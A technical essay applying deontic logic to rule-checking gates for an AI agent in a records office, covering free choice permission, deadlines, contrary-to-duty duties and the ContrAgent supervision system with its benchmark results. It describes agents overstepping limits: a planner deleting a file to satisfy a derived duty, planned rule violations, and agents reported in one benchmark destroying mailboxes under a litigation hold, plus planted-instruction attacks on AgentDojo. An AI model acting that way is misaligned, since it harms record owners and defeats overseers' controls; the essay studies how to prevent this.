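    (resource has encrypted && resource.encrypted) ||
    (resource has personal && !resource.personal &&
     resource has confidential && !resource.confidential)
};
```

The "has" tests prevent the errors. File 17 has neither classification, so the agent can export it only after encrypting it. The gate reaches the same result as reasoning by cases without storing any disjunction. However, the ban on unencrypted export also covers files that nobody knows anything about.

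### Looking the fact up, or waiting for it

The agent can often find out which condition holds. Roos recommends collecting more information when the cases lead to different conclusions, and this is clearly best for the two credentials, since the agent can ask the archive which one it revoked. File 17 doesn't need a lookup, because both cases require encryption and the agent can encrypt the file at once. Even an office that prefers lookups can use reasoning by cases to identify the questions whose answers would change what the agent must do.

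If a lookup fails or returns the same disjunction that prompted it, the gate can block the call until someone supplies the missing fact. This is usually right for exports and deletions. For example, the office can leave records 17 and 18 where they are until the court clarifies its order. It would only use some extra storage space and perhaps miss a retention deadline.

Blocking doesn't help when the duty is to act. Suppose the agent has already sent a restricted file to the wrong address. Within an hour, the agent must tell the privacy officer if the file was personal, or the file's owner if it was confidential. The classification service is down, so the agent can't check which it was. If the agent waits for the answer, it may break whichever rule applies, so it should notify both people, unless telling one of them would disclose something that person isn't allowed to know.

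## Rules that offer a choice between actions

Under rule 5 of the records office, when a person asks for a copy of their own record, the agent may mail the copy or export it. The rule's author presumably meant that the agent could choose either. In standard deontic logic, however, the rule means only that at least one of the two actions is permitted, so the other may still be forbidden. Duties cause a different problem, because in this logic a duty to encrypt a file implies a duty to encrypt it or delete it.

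### Two readings of "may"

In standard deontic logic, P(mail ∨ export) is true if at least one acceptable run contains either action, so it means that at least one of the two is permitted. The officer has not approved the export of record 17. The agent mails the file in one of the acceptable runs and exports it in none, so P(mail ∨ export) is true although P(export) is false. An agent that read the formula as permission to choose either action could export personal data without approval.

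The other reading, free choice permission, makes each of the two permitted:

P(x ∨ y) → P(x) ∧ P(y)

In *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, Governatori and Rotolo (2019) start from von Wright's remark that someone who says "you may work or relax" normally leaves the choice to the listener.

### Why free choice cannot simply be added

Adding this formula to standard deontic logic has a drastic effect. Let "leak" stand for mailing the file to a newspaper.

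1. read → (read ∨ leak) is a tautology.
2. P(read) → P(read ∨ leak), by inheritance, which holds for permissions as well as duties.
3. P(read ∨ leak) → P(read) ∧ P(leak), by free choice.
4. P(read) → P(leak), from 2 and 3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any permission now permits everything, including neglecting any duty, so nothing is obligatory. But standard deontic logic makes every tautology obligatory, so the combined system contradicts itself.

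Governatori and Rotolo trace the problem to inheritance. The derivation does not use the definition of permission as the absence of a ban, so a language with separate, explicit grants has the same problem if it derives a grant for x ∨ y from a grant for x.

Dropping inheritance is not enough. Suppose the logic only lets us replace a formula with a logically equivalent one, and let "send" stand for mailing the file outside the office:

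1. P(read), from rule 1.
2. "read" is equivalent to (read ∧ send) ∨ (read ∧ ¬send).
3. P((read ∧ send) ∨ (read ∧ ¬send)), by substitution.
4. P(read ∧ send), by free choice.

These steps turn permission to read a file into permission to read it and mail it out. They also yield permission to read it and delete it. Piazza and Sabatini give a case in which unrestricted free choice permits someone not to pay a bill they must pay, even when no disjunction comes from weakening.

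We could give up substitution too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way, truthmaker semantics, which interprets a sentence by the exact states that make it true. A state of rain is enough for "it rains". But "it rains and the sun shines, or it rains and the sun doesn't shine" needs a state of rain combined with a state of the sun, so the two sentences differ in meaning. Likewise, a grant to read would concern reading alone. Governatori and Rotolo object that without substitution, O(encrypt ∨ delete) and O(¬encrypt ∧ ¬delete) no longer contradict each other. A program that checks a policy for conflicts could then miss an obvious one.

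### Free choice with a guard

Governatori and Rotolo instead keep substitution and restrict free choice to strong permission, the kind that comes from an explicit grant. Writing Strong and Weak for the two kinds of permission, their main principles are:

```
Strong(x ∨ y) ∧ O(¬x)              →  Strong(y)
Strong(x ∨ y) ∧ Weak(x) ∧ Weak(y)  →  Strong(x) ∧ Strong(y)
```

The first removes a forbidden option from the choice. The second turns the options that remain into separate permissions.

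This works well for rule 5. Without the officer's approval, rule 2 yields O(¬export), so the agent may mail the copy but not export it. Once the officer approves, the ban lapses and the agent may do either. The paper assumes that someone resolves conflicts between rules before anyone derives duties and permissions from them, so this result holds only if the office has already decided that rule 2 prevails over rule 5.

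If a rule offers five options and three are forbidden, the first principle removes those three one at a time, and the second then grants each of the other two. Governatori and Rotolo reject a single formula that would remove some forbidden options and grant all the rest at once, because it could remove only two of the three and grant the third, contradicting the ban. If every option is forbidden, even the guarded principles lead to a contradiction, so an office that later bans mailing copies must also revise rule 5.

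A ban can be part of a larger duty, such as O(¬export ∧ log). Without inheritance, O(¬export) does not follow, so the first principle would fail to remove the export. Governatori and Rotolo therefore offer a version of the principle that tests whether any duty entails ¬export.

Separate permissions matter because other rules can depend on them. In one of the paper's examples, a shop lets customers who bought clothes online that don't fit exchange the item or keep it and take a partial refund, but not both. A customer who has permission to exchange the item and chooses to do so must return it in its original package. On the standard reading, the permission to exchange never follows from the choice, so the duty to use the original package doesn't follow either. With the guard, choosing the exchange forbids the refund. This leaves a permission to exchange, so the duty follows.

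Under default-deny, the guard protects less than it seems to. Suppose no rule mentions share_link, the tool that puts a file on the web. Reading file 17 and sharing it is weakly permitted, and so is reading it without sharing it. Substituting an equivalent formula turns Strong(read) into Strong((read ∧ share) ∨ (read ∧ ¬share)), and the second principle yields Strong(read ∧ share). Two of the paper's six systems also keep inheritance, which yields Strong(share). In those two systems, one grant can permit every action that no rule forbids, so default-deny becomes default-allow.

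Governatori and Rotolo describe a similar "controlled" explosion, in which a strongly permitted tautology turns every weak permission into a strong one. A harmless-looking rule such as "the agent may attach a cover letter or leave it out" is such a tautology. They suggest an axiom that no tautology is strongly permitted, but this would not block the step from reading to sharing. A gate can avoid both problems by applying the two principles only to choices that the office actually wrote.

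### Choices in theories of reasons

Horty's theory also has difficulty with choices. Suppose the office makes rule 5 a duty, Request → (Mail ∨ Export), and the officer has approved the export. The only extension contains Mail ∨ Export but neither action by itself. The agent therefore has a reason to supply a copy but no reason to mail one, which is odd because mailing one is a good response to the request.

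We might add the principle that a reason for a choice is a reason for each option. This gives the rules Request → Mail and Request → Export. The request triggers both, and nothing defeats either, so the agent must send the person two copies.

The solution is to move the action into the condition. As Governatori and Rotolo report, Nicholas Asher and Daniel Bonevac define a strong permission to do x as x > OK, where > is a conditional with exceptions and OK means that no sanction follows. Rule 5 becomes

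Request > ((Mail ∨ Export) > OK)

If a person has asked, mailing or exporting the copy is normally acceptable. A conditional that covers "mail or export" covers each action, so each is acceptable. This does not create a duty to do both, because neither action appears as a conclusion. Rule 2 can be a more specific conditional, (Export ∧ Personal ∧ ¬Approved) > ¬OK, which overrides the permission to export record 17 but not the permission to mail it.

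This approach therefore agrees with the guarded principle on rule 5. But it too must restrict substitution, or Mail > OK would lead to (Mail ∧ Leak) > OK. Asher and Bonevac's logic does restrict it, and Governatori and Rotolo object that, as a result, sentences that seem to mean the same get formulas that are not equivalent. Their example is a rule from some card games, which can be written as "the first player must not play a trump" or "the first player is forbidden to play a trump". In an office where several people write rules, this would constantly cause errors.

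### Ross's paradox

In 1941, Alf Ross pointed out that if someone ought to mail a letter, it seems to follow that they ought to mail it or burn it. This inference again uses inheritance, which also derives O(encrypt ∨ delete) from O(encrypt) for the office's agent.

Suppose a planner treats every derived duty as a goal and looks for the fastest call that achieves it. Encrypting file 17 requires a key from a slow service, while deleting it takes one quick call. The planner deletes the file, marks "encrypt or delete" as done, and can no longer encrypt the file.

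The usual reply is that the derived duty doesn't cancel the original one. Every acceptable run still includes encrypting the file, so an agent that deletes it instead meets the weaker duty and violates the stronger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a pragmatic explanation by Héctor-Neri Castañeda. Nobody who knows that John ought to mail the letter would say only that he ought to mail it or burn it, so the sentence sounds wrong even though it is true.

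This is a good defence of the logic, and it is enough for a gate that checks each call against all the duties. It doesn't help a program that receives the derived duty without the original. If a model receives only the reminder "outstanding: encrypt or delete", nothing in it indicates that deletion is wrong. A report that counts fulfilled duties would also count destroying the file as fulfilling one. The planner should therefore take its goals from the written rules and use derived duties only to check its plans.

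The reply also fails if someone has added unrestricted free choice to make rule 5 work:

```
O(encrypt)
O(encrypt ∨ delete)    by inheritance
P(encrypt ∨ delete)    by axiom D
P(delete)              by free choice
```

The harmless disjunction has become permission to delete.

### Duties without inheritance

A logic can also block Ross's inference directly. In the input/output logics of Parent and van der Torre, a statement is a duty only if it is equivalent to the conclusion of a rule that the facts trigger, or to several such conclusions combined. For a medical file with personal data and no approval, the duties are "encrypt", "don't export", and the two together. "Encrypt or delete" isn't equivalent to any of these, so it isn't a duty.

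These logics also stop the agent from splitting a joint duty. Suppose it must copy a record to the archive and delete the original, O(copy ∧ delete). With inheritance, O(delete) follows, and an agent that pursues this duty alone destroys the only copy. Parent and van der Torre use an example from Lou Goble in which guests ought to sing and dance for Gene, who loves both together but can't tolerate either alone. Fred only dances, and Gene's tantrum ruins the party. It would be strange to say that Fred had fulfilled a duty to dance.

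Chains of duties need similar care. Suppose an agent must encrypt a file and, once it is encrypted, delete the unencrypted original. Many logics combine these rules into an unconditional duty to delete the original, which would be disastrous if the encryption failed. One of Parent and van der Torre's systems derives only the joint duty to encrypt and delete. They compare the case to advice to exercise hard every day and to eat heartily if you do, which gives someone who doesn't exercise no reason to eat heartily.

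Giving up inheritance has costs. A duty to notify the officer within one hour no longer implies a duty to notify the officer, so a rule that depends on the second duty won't apply. Reasoning by cases, which let the agent act when it knew only that a file was personal or confidential, also becomes less reliable. Suppose the rules are

```
(personal, encrypt)
(confidential, encrypt ∧ watermark)
```

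The agent should encrypt the file in either case. But without inheritance, the first case yields only "encrypt" and the second only "encrypt ∧ watermark". Neither duty appears in both cases, so the agent has no duty. Parent and van der Torre give a counterexample of this form and leave a fix to future work. A rule writer can avoid the problem by splitting the second rule into one for encryption and one for watermarking. Actions should share a rule only when doing one without the other would be wrong.

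### When the tool determines the outcome

The agent makes the choice in rule 5, but sometimes the software behind a tool makes it. Suppose export_file normally writes to the office's archive but switches to an outside mirror when the archive is full. The agent can't tell in advance where a file will go. If file 17 may go to the archive but not to the mirror, may the agent call export_file on it?

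In logics of action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an action is strongly permitted if carrying it out always leads to an acceptable state, and forbidden if it always leads to a violation. The call to export_file is neither. A gate that blocks only forbidden actions would allow it, while a gate that requires strong permission would block it.

*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) separates the two standards. An action *ensures* an outcome if the outcome follows whatever else happens, and *admits* it if the outcome is possible. In Shi's example, a new factory will dump a pollutant into a river. Another factory upstream may already dump up to 60 grams a day, and more than 100 grams in total kills the fish. The new factory can ensure that the fish survive only by dumping at most 40 grams. Any amount up to 100 grams admits their survival, because the other factory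 might dump nothing.

A city rule that permits "any amount as long as the fish is not killed" could therefore set the limit at 40 grams or at 100. Shi calls these strong permissions, because they cover *every* action that meets the standard. The definition does not depend on whether a rule explicitly grants those actions. A weak permission means that *some* permitted action meets the standard. Suppose a contract also sets a minimum amount:

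| | Ensures that the fish survive | Admits that the fish survive |
|---|---|---|
| Every such action is permitted | The city permits any amount up to 40 g | The city permits any amount up to 100 g |
| Some such action is permitted | The contract requires at least 30 g, and 35 g is safe | The contract requires at least 50 g, so survival depends on the other factory |

Shi proves that none of the four can be defined in terms of the other three. They reduce to two only when there is a single agent and each action has exactly one result. An office whose tools can behave unpredictably must therefore specify which standard it means. The time needed to check a given model against such a formula grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. The theory covers only single steps, so it does not yet handle a rule such as "one ice cream per day", where the morning's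 choice changes what is permitted in the afternoon.

Shi's definitions also show how the agent's choice differs from the tool's. If every call that ensures "archive or mirror" is permitted, then so is every call that ensures the archive and every call that ensures the mirror. The reverse doesn't hold, because the call to export_file ensures that the file reaches one of the two places but doesn't guarantee which one, so separate permissions for the two destinations don't cover it.

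These strong permissions are very broad. Permission to make any call that ensures the requester gets a copy also covers a call that delivers the copy and posts it on the web. A rule with a phrase like "by any method that reaches the person" should therefore specify the outcomes to avoid as well as the one to achieve.

For disclosure and deletion, the gate should require a call to ensure an acceptable outcome, because the damage may be permanent. This standard would be too strict for a duty to notify someone, since no mail tool can guarantee delivery. In that case, the agent may have to use a call that admits success without ensuring it, and then check the result. The best solution for export_file is to change the tool so that it requires a destination argument and returns an error instead of switching to the mirror. Each call would then have only one possible destination.

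### Wordings for "either", "exactly one" and "any of"

An author can avoid most of these problems by never relying on "or" alone to convey a rule's meaning. In the table, P means an explicit grant, and every grant remains subject to rule 2.

| Meaning | Wording | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| May do either | "The agent may mail the copy. It may also export it." | P(mail), P(export) |
| May do either, but not both | "The agent may mail the copy or export it, but must not do both for the same request." | P(mail), P(export), O(¬(mail ∧ export)) |
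| May do any of them | "The agent may mail the copy, export it, or do both." | P(mail), P(export), P(mail ∧ export) |
| Must do at least one | "The agent must mail the copy, export it, or do both. The agent chooses." | O(mail ∨ export), P(mail), P(export), P(mail ∧ export) |
| Must do exactly one | "The agent must either mail the copy or export it, and must not do both. The agent chooses." | O(mail ∨ export), O(¬(mail ∧ export)), P(mail), P(export) |
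| Must follow someone else's choice | "The agent must use the method that the requester names." | If the requester names mail, O(mail); if export, O(export) |

In Cedar, the first wording is a grant with a list of actions:

```
permit (principal,
        action in [Action::"send_mail", Action::"export_file"],
        resource)
when   { context.requester == resource.subject };
```

Cedar checks each call separately, and a ban always overrides a grant, so the list behaves like guarded free choice. The engine never derives a permission for a disjunction, so one permission can't lead to permission for everything. But the list also lets the agent mail the copy and then export it. To enforce "not both", the gate has to record the first call and refuse the second.

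Rule 5 could then read: "When a person asks for a copy of their own record, the agent may mail the copy. If rule 2 allows the export, the agent may export the copy instead. It must not do both for the same request."

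## Deadlines, follow-up duties and duties after a violation

At ten o'clock the agent exports file 17, which contains personal data, without the records officer's approval. The gate allows the call because nobody has classified the file. The agent has broken rule 2, and rule 6 now requires it to notify the officer by eleven. Instead, it tells the clerk that the export is done and makes no more calls.

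### Getting a required call to happen

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) distinguishes two powers that an enforcing program may have, the power to suppress a system's actions and the power to cause them. A policy is enforceable if some program with the available powers can keep the system compliant at all times. A gate can only suppress actions, which is enough for rule 2, but rule 6 needs something that can cause a notice to be sent.

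A gate can block every other tool call until the agent sends the notice, but this has no effect on an agent that has stopped calling tools. The software that runs the agent can also prevent the task from ending. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes such a check, which lets a task finish only when the agent has satisfied all its active mandatory obligations. This keeps the run open, but the model may still fail to send the notice.

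Letting ordinary software perform the duty is more reliable. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes a process engine that carries out certain steps itself. In its example, a user sets a deadline, and the engine executes the pending step exactly when the deadline arrives. The records office could have a timer send a standard notice at 10:55 if the agent has not sent one. This works when the office can write the notice in advance, but not when the notice must explain why the agent exported the file.

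Blocking an action can itself cause a breach because, according to *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), an approval creates a duty to finish what was approved. If the officer approves the export of file 20 and rejects that of file 21, the agent must export file 20 and must not export file 21. If a gate blocked both exports, the agent would fail in its duty to export file 20. The pending duties are the actions authorised in the latest decision that have no evidence of completion.

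### What a deadline changes

Without a deadline, the duty to notify is □(export → ◇notify), where "export" means an unapproved export and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". An agent that exports the file and then makes a thousand other calls without notifying anyone has still not violated the formula, because the next call could be the notice. The same is true of every finite trace, so no monitor can report a violation. Requirements like this are called liveness properties. *Event Systems and Access Control* interprets obligations this way as a first approximation, but notes that real-time deadlines may be more natural.

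With a limit of 60 seconds, the duty becomes □(export → ◇[0,60] notify). If the export happens at 10:00:00 and a complete log shows no notice by 10:01:00, the agent has violated the rule, whatever it does afterwards. The monitor needs a clock, because if it runs only when the agent makes a call, an idle agent can miss the deadline without being detected.

*Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) gives each obligation a start time and a deadline. In one example, the obligation starts when a patient's hospital stay ends and is due 12 hours later. The deadline may be infinite, in which case no finite trace violates the obligation. A deadline can also be an event. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes logics with the operator O(ρ ≤ δ), which requires ρ no later than δ. For example, an agent might have to send a notice before its next export.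 If it never exports again, the notice is never overdue.

A time limit can depend on the case, as when the office calculates the time allowed for a notice from the number of people named in the file. Metric first-order temporal logic can't express this directly, because its time limits must be constants. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) solves the problem by calculating the absolute deadline when the duty arises and recording it with the triggering event. The monitor then only has to compare two recorded times.

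### The life of an obligation

Rule 6 is one sentence, but each unapproved export creates a separate duty with its own history.

| State | When the duty enters it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The triggering event occurs | The rule, the event, who must act and what will count as fulfilment |
| Pending | The duty is in force and not yet fulfilled | The absolute deadline and anything the duty is waiting for |
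| Discharged | An authorised actor does what is required, in time and with effect | The act, its actor, time and result, and a link to this duty |
| Waived | Someone with authority, or a dispensation like those in AgenticRei, releases the agent | Who or what released it, when and why |
| Violated | The deadline passes without a discharge or waiver | The missed deadline and evidence that the log is complete up to it |

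Recent systems for language-model agents divide this history differently. In *TraceGrant* (2026), an obligation is pending, active, verified or waived, and a pending obligation becomes active when the steps it depends on are complete. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that delegate work to each other. An agent that receives a request has no duty to do the work until it accepts. When it reports that it has finished, the requesting agent checks the evidence against an agreed criterion before the duty counts as discharged.

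Violation is the hardest state to establish. If a required notice is missing from a log, the agent may not have sent it, or nobody may have been logging the mail system. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows three verdicts: violation, no violation and undetermined. To find a violation, a judge needs evidence that the duty was due, a complete record of the period in which the agent could have fulfilled it, and no valid fulfilment in that record. To find fulfilment, the judge doesn't need the whole record, but does need evidence that the act took effect and that the effect lasted until the deadline.

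In one case, two agents had to restore a secure connection setting and keep it in place until a deadline. Both applied the same patch, but in one run a later change undid it. If the log contains only the patch, it is identical for both runs, so no reasoning from it can tell them apart.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 398 pairs of runs, one compliant and one not. When they removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether a message had arrived or whether the actor had authority, the number of pairs with identical records rose from 4 to 328. Restoring the evidence made the records differ in 321 of those pairs. The pairs were chosen to test these kinds of evidence, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary logs fail. In a separate sample of 360 ordinary runs, human annotators found 43 violations and could not settle 29 cases.

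A successful result from send_mail is weak evidence of compliance with rule 6, since the message may bounce ten minutes later. The rule should also specify what happens after the eleven o'clock deadline. A notice at noon is still useful, so the duty to notify should continue, but missing the deadline still counts as a violation.

### Actions that create duties

The situation calculus is a logic in which a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) uses it to define when duties begin and end. A statement F is obligatory in situation s if F is true in every situation "deontically accessible" from s. Standard deontic logic defines obligation in the same way, but with acceptable worlds instead of sequences of actions.

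In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked again. Locking it ends that duty and creates another, to notify the manager. The central theorem has three parts:

- An action associated with a duty to bring about F makes F obligatory in the next situation.
- If F is obligatory and the next action leaves F false, F remains obligatory.
- If F is obligatory and F is true after the next action, the obligation ends.

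With the second part, the author does not have to list every action that leaves a duty unchanged, such as reading another record. Avoiding such lists is a version of the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence of stating compactly what an action does not affect.

F needs careful wording in the third part. Suppose the office uses a single fact, Notified, which stays true once the officer has received a notice. A second unapproved export creates a new duty to notify, but the agent's next action ends that duty, whatever the action is, because Notified is still true from the first notice. The fact should name the export, as in Notified(export 2). The third part also doesn't suit duties to maintain something, because a duty to keep a door locked would end as soon as someone locked it. The theorem has no deadlines, so a duty can persist but never become overdue.

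### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a gate that also tracks duties. Each rule is a contract with two formulas. The *assumption* specifies what the agent's environment must provide, and the *guarantee* specifies what the agent must do in that case. For rule 6, the assumption could be that the mail server accepts messages, and the guarantee could be □(export → ◇notify).

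The basic statements in these formulas are tests, such as "the refund is at most $42", that ordinary code can run on calls, results, permissions and counters. A language model can draft the contracts but is not used to check them.

ContrAgent compiles each contract into two automata, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee. Both advance one step for each action the agent takes. ContrAgent adds a tool's result to the record of the call and doesn't count it as a separate step. In practice, the program keeps the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied and updates it after every event, without building the full automata. The computation needed for each check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

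A contract is idle if its assumption has permanently failed. It fails if its guarantee has permanently failed but its assumption has not. Otherwise it is active, which may mean that a duty is still pending. Writing the assumption and guarantee as separate formulas lets an operator see whether the agent neglected to send the notice or the mail server was down.

A guarantee in ContrAgent can require a follow-up tool call either at the agent's *next* action or eventually. If the call must come next, ContrAgent sends the model a message asking for it as soon as the trigger occurs, and rejects any other call. If the call is only required eventually, the formula sets no deadline, so the end of the session serves as one. ContrAgent then lists every duty still pending in a message and asks the agent to perform them. If the agent doesn't, the contract fails.

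This is less suitable for rule 6's one-hour limit because the formal model counts actions and handles real time only through an extra test that reads timestamps. Checks run when events occur, so the office would still need a timer to detect a missed deadline while the agent is idle.

Next-action duties can also conflict. If one contract requires a notice immediately after an export and another requires a log entry immediately after it, no call satisfies both. ContrAgent checks for conflicts by testing whether all the contracts can be satisfied together, but it misses this one because a trace with no export satisfies both contracts. To find the conflict, whoever writes the contracts has to add the condition that an export occurs.

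The main experiment used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains with explicit operating procedures. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks in each domain:

| Condition | Permitted goals completed | Forbidden goals blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
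| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker version of the model, the prompt's safety score fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate dropped to 68%, because blocking calls doesn't make a model better able to finish a task. Even with the stronger model, success in the healthcare domain fell from 90% to 83%. The agent was told that a call had been blocked and could have tried again, but it didn't.

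The contracts covered less on recordings. Replayed over 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs by 23 models, they caught about 75%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the rest to gaps in what the contracts cover. The other three benchmarks also used recordings:

- **AgentDojo.** The contracts reduced successful planted-instruction attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. They took the list of legitimate recipients partly from each task's reference solution, which a real office wouldn't have.
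- **R-Judge.** On 571 records of safe and unsafe behaviour, ContrAgent achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 91.8%, compared with about 89% for people. The contracts came from the benchmark's own list of risks.
- **τ²-bench.** Claude 3.7 solved 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but never without breaking a procedural rule. Most of this came from one rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the rates of reliable and compliant success were 59%, 26% and 19%.

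These are good results for a gate. However, none of them isolates the effect of the messages about pending duties, so it is unclear how often those messages get an agent to act.

### Chisholm's puzzle with an export

Rule 6 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only once another duty has been violated. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how hard such duties are to formalise. His example concerns a man who ought to help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if and only if he goes. In the records office it becomes:

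1. The agent must not export file 17.
2. If it exports the file, it must notify the officer.
3. If it doesn't export the file, it must not notify the officer (who has had enough false alarms).
4. The agent exported the file.

The four sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. A formal version should preserve both properties. The usual version in standard deontic logic, which *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) also finds inconsistent, leads to a contradiction:

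```
1. O(¬export)
2. export → O(notify)
3. O(¬export → ¬notify)
4. export
5. O(notify)       from 2 and 4
6. O(¬notify)      from 1 and 3, by axiom K
```

Under axiom D, sentences 5 and 6 can't both be true. Writing the two conditionals in the same form doesn't help. If sentence 2 becomes O(export → notify), it follows from sentence 1 by inheritance and no longer gives the agent a duty to notify. If sentence 3 becomes ¬export → O(¬notify), it follows from sentence 4, because a conditional with a false condition is true.

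Dating the duties solves the puzzle for an export, since the agent had to refrain from exporting until ten and had to notify after ten. But *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes that some versions of the puzzle involve no change over time. In one, there ought to be no dogs, and if there are none, there ought to be no warning signs. An office has the same structure if a shared folder must contain no personal data and must carry a privacy warning only when it does. While the data stay there, the ban and the duty to warn apply at the same time.

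### Duties given what has already happened

The standard response is an obligation with two places. O(x | c) means that x is true in all the best worlds in which c is true. For file 17, the possible runs might rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. No export and no notice
2. No export, but a false alarm
3. An export with a notice
4. An export without a notice

The best run overall has neither an export nor a notice. Among the runs with an export, the best has a notice, so O(notify | export) is true. This duty doesn't conflict with O(¬notify | ¬export), because the two apply to different runs. The general ban on exports also doesn't imply O(¬export | export), which no run with an export could satisfy.

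This works only if the condition describes something settled. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) takes from Bengt Hansson's 1969 work the idea that duties must be consistent with what has already happened, because it cannot be undone. A planner should therefore put only recorded events in the condition. If it includes its own intention to export, the ban stops applying before the agent has broken it, and the only remaining duty is to send a notice afterwards.

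Constrained input/output logic reaches the same verdict by removing rules. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, works through Chisholm's original example. In the office's terms, the rules are

```
(⊤, ¬export)   (¬export, ¬notify)   (export, notify)
```

and the input is "export". If the logic may reuse its output as input, the first two rules yield ¬notify and the third yields notify, which is a contradiction. The constrained version requires the output to be consistent with a set of constraints, here the fact that the export happened. It then keeps as many rules as it can. Any set that includes the first rule yields ¬export and fails the test. The other two rules pass together, and the output is "notify" on both the credulous and the sceptical readings.

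The output no longer contains the ban, although the agent has just violated it. A log built from the output alone would show a duty to notify but no violation, so the office has to record violations separately by comparing the original rules with the facts. An approved export is an exception that lifts the ban and creates no duty to notify, while an unapproved export violates the ban. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) observes that exceptions and violations call for opposite priorities between the original duty and the follow-up duty, and that a logic needs a mechanism for both.

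Steen also built a program, *rio*, that computes a finite list from which all the current duties follow. Most earlier procedures could only test whether a given statement was a duty, so an agent in a new situation would have had to guess which statements to test.

### A new form of deontic explosion

The derivation from two rules about record 17 showed that conflicting duties can make everything obligatory. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) proves that a single violated duty can have a similar effect. The result concerns a series of systems that José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed between 1997 and 2022. In these systems, a statement is obligatory relative to a context, which is a set of possible worlds.

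The paper's example is about exam grades, but the same argument works for four ways of handling a file, from best to worst: (A) don't export it, (B) export it encrypted, (C) export it unencrypted to a partner, or (D) publish it on the web. It seems harmless to give the agent two duties, to do A given A or B, and to do C given C or D.

1. Given A or B, it ought to do A or C. (In this context, "A or C" amounts to A.)
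2. Given C or D, it ought to do A or C, for the same reason.
3. Given A, B, C or D, it ought to do A or C. (What is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in their union.)
4. Given B, C or D, it ought to do A or C. (A duty remains in any narrower context where the agent can still fulfil it.)
5. Given B, C or D, it ought to do C, since A is no longer available.

These steps imply that once the agent can't avoid an export, it must send the file unencrypted, even though it could encrypt it. Step 3 is reasoning by cases, which earlier let the agent encrypt a file that was personal or confidential. Under the ranking of runs described above, step 3 is valid but step 4 is not. "A or C" was obligatory only because A was best, and once A is unavailable, B is best.

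A different selection of the axioms gives a worse result, because once an agent violates any duty, every statement that is still possible becomes obligatory. After the export, the agent would have to both notify the officer and not notify them.

Kjos-Hanssen also shows that every model of the strongest 1997 system has no duties, only trivial duties, or just one real duty, which is to avoid one particular world. Such a system can't express the ban on exporting file 17, because the ban has to exclude two worlds, one with a notice and one without. The proof checker Lean has verified these results, which count against particular axioms. A gate that applies "if exported, then notify" directly to recorded events uses none of those axioms. The risk arises when an engineer adds general principles for combining conditional duties because each looks reasonable.

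### Planning to break a rule

So far the agent's violation was a mistake. AOPL with penalties lets a planner choose one. Tummala and Inclezan add statements of the form penalty(r, p), which charge p points at each step where rule r applies and the agent doesn't comply. For the records office, this could be:

```
ban(F):   obl(¬export(F))  if personal(F), ¬approved(F)
tell(F):  obl(notify(F))   if breached(F), ¬notified(F)
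penalty(ban(F), 3)
penalty(tell(F), 1)
```

The planner loses three points for an unapproved export and one more for each step it takes without sending the notice. This recurring penalty gives the planner a reason to notify promptly even without a deadline.

An answer-set solver then looks for the best plan that reaches the goal. In non-emergency mode it minimises penalties first and time second, and in emergency mode it does the reverse. The main test domain is a small town with traffic rules. On one trip, the emergency plan took 30 time units and incurred 15 penalty points for speeding and ignoring a "Do not enter" sign. The non-emergency plan took 67 units, included a stop for a school bus and incurred no points.

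Tummala and Inclezan assign a 50-point penalty for breaking rules that protect pedestrians and children, and add a hard constraint that excludes any plan incurring it. In one emergency, an older planner that ignored the rules found a two-step route past people crossing the street. The new planner took three steps because it stopped for them, but it also drove at 85 mph where the limit was 25. The penalty is three points for any speed 20 mph or more over the limit, so driving at 65 mph, which counted as equally fast, would not have reduced it.

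Planning took less than half a second in a simpler domain of rooms and doors but about 4 to 19 seconds in the traffic domain, which could be too slow for an agent whose situation changes between tool calls.

Letting an agent plan a violation is most clearly acceptable in a simulation, which Tummala and Inclezan give as one purpose of the system. Policymakers can use it to see how people who want to avoid penalties might exploit a rule, without anyone being harmed. In real operation, the violation should serve a goal that plainly matters more than the rule, such as a rescue.

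The names of the two modes are misleading, because even the non-emergency planner will break a rule if no compliant plan reaches the goal. In both modes the goal is fixed, and ordinary penalties only count against a plan. Given an ordinary request to free up storage, the planner would destroy mailboxes under a litigation hold, as some agents in *Unfinished-Bench* did. The office should make such bans hard constraints and let the planner return "no acceptable plan".

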